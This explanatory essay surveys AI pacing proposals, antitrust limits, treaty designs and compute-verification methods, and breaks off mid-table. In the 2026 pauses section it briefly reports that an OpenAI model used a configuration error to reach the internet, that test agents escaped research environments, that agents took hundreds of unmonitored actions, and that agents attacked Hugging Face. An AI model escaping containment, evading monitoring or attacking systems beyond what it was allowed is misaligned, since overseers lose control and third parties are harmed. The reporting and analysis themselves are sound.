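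In his first essay, of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposes a three-step plan. In step one, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In step two, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". In step three, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

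Anthropic committed itself immediately and alone to the first step, admitting evaluators, but made no such promise about the second, slowing down. This fits the payoff table, since admitting evaluators reduces a company's lead only a little, while slowing down reduces it a lot. Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels would greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it well. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not have learned much about the risks from models that weak. He also says that coordinated pacing would provide the time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", whereas a company slowing down alone cannot expect to keep its advantage.

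By 30 November he was asking for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for one:

- Companies assess the risks of their models. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, they would do so before training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models, and a regulator can block a release or even internal training.
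- Embedded evaluators work inside every frontier company.
- Speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports.
- Further measures control the overall pace of frontier development.

Amodei still rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, he doesn't want to lose its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. It is fair to ask this of anyone who cites rivals as the reason to continue. If the answer is no, the real obstacle to stopping is something other than rivals, and an agreement with them would not remove it.

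On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test at the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can track what a model is doing.

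OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so a lower score is better. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that improves fairly steadily as models grow. But the score depends on the text, so developers would have to use the same test material. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at breaking into computers without improving its predictions of text, which may be why OpenAI would use other evaluations as well. The post includes no figure for any threshold and doesn't specify who would decide that a company had reached it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in a message that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reprints.

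OpenAI wants common standards for reasons that fit both games. The company says that shared standards keep careful developers from falling behind, which is the prisoner's dilemma. It also complains of making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", which is the stag hunter's problem. To help, it has decided to publish its own perplexity scores over time, so rivals will know more about how close they are to OpenAI. By Armstrong and his co-authors' reasoning, this could calm a moderately hostile race, but it could also encourage a bitter rival that finds itself just behind.

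### The pauses of 2026

Both companies slowed down without waiting for a law. OpenAI held back some training in August, after the Hugging Face incident. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

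During the break, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they succeeded by several routes. The agents also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in the year, had found a way for agents to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, though the two groups had not verified this. Altman and Brockman write that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but give no figure.

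Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later estimated that this used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quotes him. In November he announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, because it wanted to protect its weights better and improve alignment, which means making the model do what its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision. More than 100 employees are moving to safety and security projects, joining dozens who moved earlier. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable.

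The most concrete way to judge the harm from a delay is to compare it with the developer's lead. Amodei puts that lead at a few months among US companies and, as Mathur reports, six to 12 months over Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half the lead over an American rival, and OpenAI's 11 days are about an eighth. The loss of revenue is less clear. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, and its shares rose about 7% on the day it announced the delay, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

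Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. But the company had described a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that it probably did postpone something.

These pauses count against the simple payoff table, in which a developer that is cautious alone is making a mistake. They fit Armstrong and his co-authors' model quite well, because there a leader takes more precautions the larger its lead. OpenAI and Anthropic were the two leading companies, and each paused for less time than its likely lead. Since February, Anthropic's policy has also made its willingness to hold back depend on a significant lead. Only a company that paused while it was behind, or stayed paused after its rivals had caught up, would contradict the model.

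Self-interest may also explain the pauses more simply. A company whose agents break out of their test environment risks lawsuits, stolen weights and nervous customers, so it may benefit from stopping to make repairs. In that case the pause hurts the company less than is assumed in the race models, but the company will resume work once the repairs are finished. Under either explanation, a leader can spend weeks, perhaps a few months, on safety without any agreement. The extra year or two that Amodei wants is much longer than the lead any American company has over the next one.

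### What competition law allows

If several companies agree to slow down together, they could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, which prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, warns that a court could treat coordinated pacing as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Good intentions would not necessarily protect the companies.

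Much safety cooperation is probably already lawful. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement by the two federal enforcers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. AI developers could share details of attacks, weaknesses and defences on the same basis. The statement doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development, the capabilities of their models or release dates. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research only partial protection.

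Each company can pause on its own. Competitors may also lobby together for a law, since US courts protect such lobbying under the right to petition the government. If Congress then imposes the same limit on everybody, the companies don't need an agreement with each other. They do need permission to agree among themselves how fast to develop AI.

In September Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and that they didn't need a waiver to do so. These positions don't necessarily conflict, because Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation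 in general, with no broader agreement to slow down. By October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The phrase "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, who said he becomes suspicious when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law is adequate but offered a meeting to any developer with a specific concern. The department has a business-review process, in which companies describe a plan and ask whether the department would challenge it. Approval is useful, but it doesn't change the law or stop private parties from suing, and only Congress can grant an exemption.

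Companies also lack the guidance they would normally consult. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for public comments on new guidelines in February 2026, but the comment period closed in May and no replacement has followed, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

Congress is considering a narrower exemption. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information on loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Kitson (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that it has reportedly become part of a defence bill. The exemption would make the least controversial cooperation legally safer but would not cover an agreement on the pace of AI development.

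### The charge of regulatory capture

Ferguson's suspicion is a version of an older complaint about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules or the regulator meant to restrain it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

David Sacks, a technology investor and formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has made the charge against Anthropic most persistently. In October 2025 he accused it of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which sides with him, reprints the accusation. In August 2026 Sacks called a proposed oversight body a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for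 driving licences. He predicted that models would be held up waiting for tests while China moved ahead.

David Sacks responded to Amodei's September essay with "go ahead". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his argument that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. He said they already have reasons to be careful, because they face large liability claims if their products enable a damaging cyberattack and their customers prefer predictable models. He concluded that they don't need an approval regime or a suspension of antitrust law, and that demanding these first "will look like blackmail". He also denied that METR is independent, claiming that it has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

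Other critics add that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company can easily afford but a start-up may not. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that unrestrained competition is dangerous and wants regulation, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race it wants to slow down.

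Developers have a commercial interest in shared rules, because a rule that slows everyone equally would protect whoever is ahead. Anthropic went public on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's second essay. But not all of these proposals favour the leader. Under OpenAI's thresholds, the most capable developer would reach each limit first and have to wait while others caught up. A mandatory delay before using a new model to build its successor would most hold back the company with the best model. The leaders would gain if proving that safeguards are sufficient became so expensive that only they could afford it. Exempting smaller training runs would protect most start-ups, but not a challenger about to reach the frontier.

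In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei replies that a federal law should be a minimum which states may exceed, and that obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits. He adds that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". These are significant concessions, because a company trying to capture its regulator would normally want one lenient federal rule and protection from liability. They don't address the point about METR, but a government could do that by choosing the evaluators itself and forbidding them to have financial ties to the companies they assess.

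Sacks would rely on liability instead of prior approval. This has some merit, because courts make a company pay only for the harm it actually does, so a start-up with a harmless product pays nothing. Europe will soon provide some evidence, since strict product-liability rules begin to apply there on 9 December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But courts usually act after the damage is done, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. This limits how well the threat of a lawsuit can deter a company from risking losses on the scale described in Amodei's September essay, which warned of attacks costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

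Sacks advised the two companies to "go ahead", telling them that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But Holland & Knight warns that this kind of agreement could violate the Sherman Act, and a company that stopped alone would give up its lead to the other.

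## What governments could agree on

Even if Congress slowed every American developer by law, DeepSeek and other foreign rivals could carry on at full speed.

Developers in different countries could try to close this gap with a contract, but it would be hard to rely on. No American company can send inspectors into a Chinese data centre, a Californian court's judgment is difficult to enforce in Hangzhou, and either government could order its own company to ignore the deal. Under a treaty, states make promises to each other, and each then passes laws that bind the companies on its territory. National regulators hold those companies to the rules, and a state that fails to restrain its companies is accountable to the other states.

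*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives further reasons for preferring international agreements to national rules alone. The supply chain for AI chips crosses many borders, so no country can easily track them alone. Governments also compete, and one that fears falling behind may neglect safety for the same reasons a company does. Harm crosses borders too. For example, VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

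Governments can also go back on their promises. The Open Skies Treaty allowed its members to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, but the United States left in 2020 and Russia followed a year later. Scholefield and her co-authors cite research which found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include a means of enforcement. A treaty on AI safety would not primarily concern trade or finance, so it would need to include a means of enforcement.

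### From a warning to a halt

The least demanding promise two governments could make is to warn each other when an AI system does something dangerous. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Triolo expects that an agent breaking into computers in either country would qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A government that gives a warning loses some secrecy, because it admits that one of its developers lost control of a model. It also can't give the warning until the developer notices the problem. The US government, for example, could not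 have reported the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during the week before OpenAI noticed it.

Governments could also share testing methods, so that each country can interpret the other's results. Each would remain free to release whatever it liked. But a rival could also use a good test of a dangerous ability to measure its own progress towards that ability.

Shared red lines are things that no party may do with AI, whatever the benefit. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This kind of promise is easy to make if neither side wanted to do otherwise. A red line against training models with a certain ability would be harder to accept, because a developer could cross it by accident and then have to stop. Chinese companies left thresholds like this out of their own version of the Seoul commitments.

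If governments require tests before release, their companies lose time and sometimes a product. The governments also have to trust foreign examiners, because Scholefield and her co-authors expect that only a model's home country may be able to carry out the most intrusive tests. A rule about release also doesn't cover models still inside the company. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

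The country with the most chips would lose the most from a limit on training compute, because its advantage is that it can train larger models than anyone else. It would also have to show outsiders enough of its data centres to prove that it was complying.

Under a complete halt, every party gives up the benefits of better models, in medicine as well as in weapons. The halt also prevents the leading country from extending its lead by building better models, and the others from catching up that way.

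### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and Barten's organisation, the Existential Risk Observatory, campaigns on threats to humanity's survival. After reviewing other people's proposals, Scholefield and colleagues recommend what they call a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Frontier training could continue under it unless examiners found a model too dangerous. The treaty relies heavily on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, and has four main parts:

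- The institutes set a level of training compute above which the treaty applies, decide how to count the compute, and revise the level as methods improve.
- The institutes or other public bodies test each model above that level while it is still in development. They can examine some or all of its inner workings.
- Accredited private auditors check the developer's security, its procedures for managing risk and its safety culture, meaning whether its staff really put safety first.
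- If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, through misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the governments must make sure that its development pauses.

The treaty would cover both military and civilian models and, according to the proposal, would need both the United States and China to be effective. Some other proposals would let a joint international laboratory train models that no one else may train, but this one would not.

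The authors leave the compute threshold to the institutes. Other people have suggested numbers, including the researcher Tolga Bilge, a group led by Robert Trager of Oxford, and the campaign group PauseAI. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. The thresholds in these treaty proposals are mostly lower than those that governments have used:

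| Training compute | Where the threshold appears |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | Miotti's draft treaty |
| 10²³ FLOP | Bilge's draft treaty, with a complete ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Trager's proposal for an international certification body |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | PauseAI's proposal; the EU's AI Act, for models with "systemic risk" |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | President Biden's 2023 executive order, for reporting to the government |

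The highest threshold is 100,000 times the lowest. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only pretraining compute or also the compute developers use afterwards to improve and run a model.

The treaty's main weakness is that its pause depends on tests that often can't show whether a model is dangerous. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, another researcher the paper cites, points out that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous. It may answer hard questions about biology and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon.

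The treaty is also ambiguous about a model whose results are inconclusive. The institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, which suggests the developer has to wait. But governments must enforce a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests the developer may continue. Rival states would probably argue about these cases.

Scholefield and her co-authors accept that evaluation is an immature science. They suggest that institutes could also require a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer uses several kinds of evidence to show that a risk stays below a set level. Nuclear regulators already use such levels. The American regulator aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year, but nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for a language model.

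Other researchers object that no treaty of this kind is feasible in the near future. They cite rivalry between states, the different approaches of the US, China and the EU, and slow ratification, and they would rather build on voluntary standards and existing institutions. The treaty's proponents reply that the risks are severe and that no country can contain them alone. They would start with measures each country can take by itself, such as security audits and mandatory incident reports, partly because governments may act only after seeing concrete harm. The events of 2026 partly support this, since the Hugging Face attack pushed the White House to act, but only as far as a voluntary accord.

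### An "IAEA for AI" and an "NPT for AI"

Many proposals take nuclear energy as their model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose founding statute dates from 1956, promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return they have access to civilian nuclear technology. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adapts both for AI as part of a set of four institutions:

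1. National regulators begin by requiring notice of very large training runs. Over time they could require a risk assessment before each run, and eventually their approval for both training and release.
2. An International AI Agency, the "IAEA for AI", brings these national systems into line and monitors them. It also promotes research and shares the benefits of AI. It would grow out of cooperation between the safety institutes and would later try out inspections of data centres.
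3. A Secure Chips Agreement, the "NPT for AI", allows a country to import the most advanced chips only if the agency has certified its regulation.
4. The United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models together at well-guarded sites. The joint project would start with a pilot and gradually absorb the separate ones.

The plan relies on chip controls for enforcement. A company that refuses oversight cannot accumulate enough chips for a frontier model, and a country that refuses cannot import them. Belfield thinks these controls are easier to enforce than nuclear ones because fewer companies are involved. Each sensitive nuclear good under export control has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. In exchange for chips, countries give up some freedom to decide how to regulate AI, and those in the joint project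 also give up their own frontier programmes.

If developers could train dangerous models with far fewer chips, most of this leverage would disappear. Belfield acknowledges that his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if larger models stopped being better, if algorithms became much more efficient, or if developers could spread training across many sites. But he thinks the trend towards larger models will probably continue. By 2030, he writes, a training run could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It would need about five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Governments would then need to watch only five to ten very large companies.

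The plan also suits countries friendly to the United States better than it suits China. Agreements with adversaries come in the last phase of the joint project, after the allies have combined their work. Belfield expects progress to be slow and gradual, as it was with nuclear energy, and he wrote in 2024 that governments had already taken the first steps. One was Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

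### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Nate Soares works, wants governments to stop the most advanced AI development altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out how they could do it. By superintelligence they mean AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The US and China would lead a coalition of states and make up its first executive council. The draft sets these numerical limits:

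| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in monitored facilities |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each typically performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so 16 would take about 18 days to reach the monitored level and almost five years to reach the prohibited one. A small laboratory could still do useful work, but anyone trying to train a large model in secret would need many more chips than the rules allow in an unmonitored place.

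The upper limit is strict even compared with past training runs. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another one on that scale.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, with exemptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars, though they admit that banning research is "normally a bad idea". They estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only 10²² after a little over four years, and developers could then train it without anyone's approval. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two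 years' worth of compute in one step. They think that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could keep track of them through interviews and whistleblowers.

The halt might last for decades. It could end once researchers had spent years solving alignment problems and agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. Governments might also want other problems solved first, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

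Many people who take the danger seriously would rather continue development for now and pause later, when the danger is closer and the models can help with safety research. Amodei, for example, has said that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. The authors reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, limits on training are no longer enough, and governments have to control how people run it, which is far more intrusive. This is a good argument for acting early, but it also counts against the plan as time passes. The authors thought their limits would be sufficient in 2025, but warned that progress could make them less effective. The agents that attacked Hugging Face the following July were models OpenAI had already trained.

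They also face the objection that a system for tracking chips and researchers would be useful to an authoritarian government. They admit this risk but consider the present course worse, because the first company to build a superintelligence that obeys it could give one to ten people unrivalled power. This reply will convince only people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon.

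The same is true of their central claim that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the researchers who answered put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at everything, so most put it lower. The authors accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the risk, and they offer a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building.

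### Safety research that rivals can share

Governments that aren't ready to agree to limits can still work together on safety research, but some of that research would help a rival build stronger models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) looks for the areas where this danger is smallest.

There is a Cold War precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. AI safety research is often harder to separate from work that improves the models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback,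 in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, began as safety research and also made the models more useful.

The paper has four criteria. Could the work advance AI capabilities everywhere? Could it help a rival to catch up or pull ahead? Could it expose other sensitive information? Could it give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software? The authors apply them to four areas of research:

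| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Exposure of secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Unlikely in most cases | Mostly avoidable | Possible, for example about chips and data centres | A hidden flaw could let a partner fake compliance |
| Protocols, such as common rules for reporting incidents | Very unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable | Little, though states may bend standards in their own favour |
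| Shared infrastructure, such as computers and software | Possible | Possible, but partners would probably notice | Depends on what they build | High, through misuse or backdoors |
| Methods of evaluating models | Only indirectly | Yes, if they share ways to draw out a model's full abilities | Yes, for tests of cyberattacks or weapons | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that it is less challenging for countries to cooperate on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Their ratings rest on argument rather than measurement, and they did not compare the benefits of each kind of cooperation. Their caution about evaluations is still useful to negotiators because shared testing can reveal more than a formal promise would, even though it commits a government to very little and so looks like an easy place to start.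 Two countries could safely agree on when to test a model and how to report the result. Exchanging the techniques that reveal how well a model can attack a power grid would be riskier.

Cooperation in the two areas that the paper favours could also help governments agree on stronger terms later. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists tried out methods of measuring nuclear tests in a joint experiment, which helped their governments make progress on arms control.

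### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese researchers publish together more than researchers from any other pair of countries. Their governments have talked much less about AI. The two presidents first discussed it in 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for talks devoted to it.

Trump raised the subject again on a visit to China in May 2026. A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, the South China Morning Post reported. After Xi visited Washington in September, each government published its own account of the results. The American account is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both accounts, which are nearly identical. The governments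 establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", plan another exchange for November and agree to set up a communication channel for incidents.

The clearest difference is that Washington calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI, even though the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). More importantly, neither passage defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one, or commits anyone to test, limit or delay a model. The governments did agree to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, but it concerns their armed forces.

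Trump also ruled out the more demanding terms. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him telling reporters that the US is "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed that the US leads China by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Amodei estimates the lead at six to 12 months. Trump's reasoning would rule out most forms of verification as well as a slowdown, since both require the leader to reveal something to its rival.

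The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the two sides expect to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. This goes beyond the September statements, but it is one minister's expectation, not a commitment by either country. Bessent also described the incident channel as something the governments were still setting up, more than six weeks after announcing it.

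Trump and Xi had arranged to meet again later that month at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Reports of that meeting describe an unwritten understanding that humans should keep control of military decisions. It appears broader than what Biden and Xi agreed about nuclear weapons, but without a text, each military can decide for itself which decisions the understanding covers and how much human involvement they require.

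Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be near the most that the US-China relationship allows. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still sees value in the dialogue because it could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence in each other.

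The British prime minister has called for a global pact on AI. Britain has some standing to do so because it hosted the Bletchley summit and helped to organise the one in Seoul, and its AI Security Institute has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic jointly with its American counterpart. But the call does not bind any other government, and Britain has no authority over the American and Chinese developers that matter most.

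## How compliance could be checked

If two governments agree to limit AI development, each will want to know whether the other is complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024) defines verification as the processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Even a moderate chance of detection can deter cheating if the penalty is large enough, so verification doesn't have to be perfect.

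Transparency lets the developer decide what to disclose, so it is weaker than verification, which requires evidence that the developer did not select. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, for example, would have developers publish safety frameworks and reports. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the developer would write the framework, write the report and choose what to leave out for reasons of security or trade secrecy. The annual audit would test whether the company followed its own framework, but not whether its report was complete.

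Verification reduces the need for trust but can't remove it, because each side still has to trust the inspectors and their instruments. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would prove compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. Verification would be much easier if developers didn't need to protect these secrets, because they could hand over their code, data and weights.

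### What a breach leaves behind

Whether anyone can check a rule depends on what a violation would leave for them to find.

| Breach | Possible evidence | Who might find it |
|---|---|---|
| A training run above the limit | Thousands of chips in use for weeks, and the electricity to run them | Satellites, power meters, inspectors |
| A skipped safety test | A model in use with no test record, or results that nobody can reproduce | An examiner with access to the model and the company's records |
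| A secret research project | Small experiments, unexplained computing time, staff who know about it | Colleagues, interviewers, spies |
| A stolen model or method | Suspicious downloads, floods of questions to the rival's model, a close resemblance between two models | Mainly the victim |

Theft is hardest to prove when what was stolen is a method. An examiner who can inspect the internals of two models may recognise that one is a copy of the other, but a method that an engineer takes to a new employer looks the same as one the employer developed independently.

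Some proposed rules can't yet be checked. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, so an obligation to monitor it cannot bind anyone until someone develops a measure. Amodei's proposed waiting periods are easier to check, because a company's internal logs should show when staff or agents first used a new model for research, though an inspector would need to be inside the company to read them.

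*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mainly by researchers at RAND, divides the task into two parts. Inspectors have to check that the work a developer reports happened as described and complied with the rules. They also have to check that the developer isn't doing other work, either on chips the inspectors know about or in a hidden data centre. The second check is needed because a forbidden project could run on 10% of a country's computing power while the other 90% is reported accurately.

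### Counting and locating chips

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a government or international agency could begin looking for hidden computing power by recording each chip as it leaves the factory, tracking its sale and comparing the total with the number that inspectors find in declared data centres. The number of missing chips would put an upper limit on how much computing power a country could be hiding.

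That bound may be uncomfortably high. Suppose a country has bought a million H100s and inspectors find 98% of them. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, the missing 20,000 could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, six times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Some of the missing chips will have broken or gone to buyers who kept poor records, so a shortfall doesn't prove cheating. China also makes its own AI chips, which wouldn't appear in foreign sales records.

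Timing a chip's replies can also help to show where it is. A computer at a known location sends the chip a message that only this chip can answer, then times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the computer. A cheat can make the chip appear farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it appear closer. The test requires a secret key inside the chip that its owner cannot extract and move to another machine.

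Finding unregistered chips is mostly a job for intelligence agencies. IFP wants American agencies to combine satellite and infrared images with intercepted communications, human sources and records from the chip supply chain. Satellites can show a new building, its cooling equipment and its connection to the grid, while infrared sensors pick up waste heat. An H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. A data centre with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes, and is very hard to hide. A data centre with 3,000 needs only about four megawatts, as many ordinary factories do, so its power use alone would not distinguish it.

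Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. An image can show that a data centre exists, but not whether its chips are used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

### Checking what the chips did

Inspectors can check a reported training run by repeating small parts of it. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights and records the data and code it uses between copies. An inspector later picks some of the intervals between copies at random, repeats the calculation from the saved weights and compares the result with the next saved copy. The two should match closely, but often not exactly, because chips can round and add numbers in slightly different ways.

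Random sampling reduces the number of intervals that must be checked. If a fraction f of the intervals is false, n random checks have a probability of 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ of finding at least one false interval. When 1% of the intervals are false, 100 checks have a 63% chance of finding one and 300 have a 95% chance. When only 0.1% are false, 300 checks have about a 26% chance. Sampling is therefore likely to detect a largely invented record but can easily miss one small alteration.

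Genuine records can still be incomplete, so inspectors also have to add up all the reported work and compare it with what the data centre could have done. Power meters help, because chips draw more electricity when they work harder. But the developer can hide work by claiming that its chips ran less efficiently than they did. If the chips ran at 50% of their maximum speed and the developer reports only enough work for 40%, it has hidden a fifth of the work. Baker and colleagues therefore list how to better estimate the efficiency of a given job as an unsolved research problem.

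They describe six methods of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance without the others:

| Method | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
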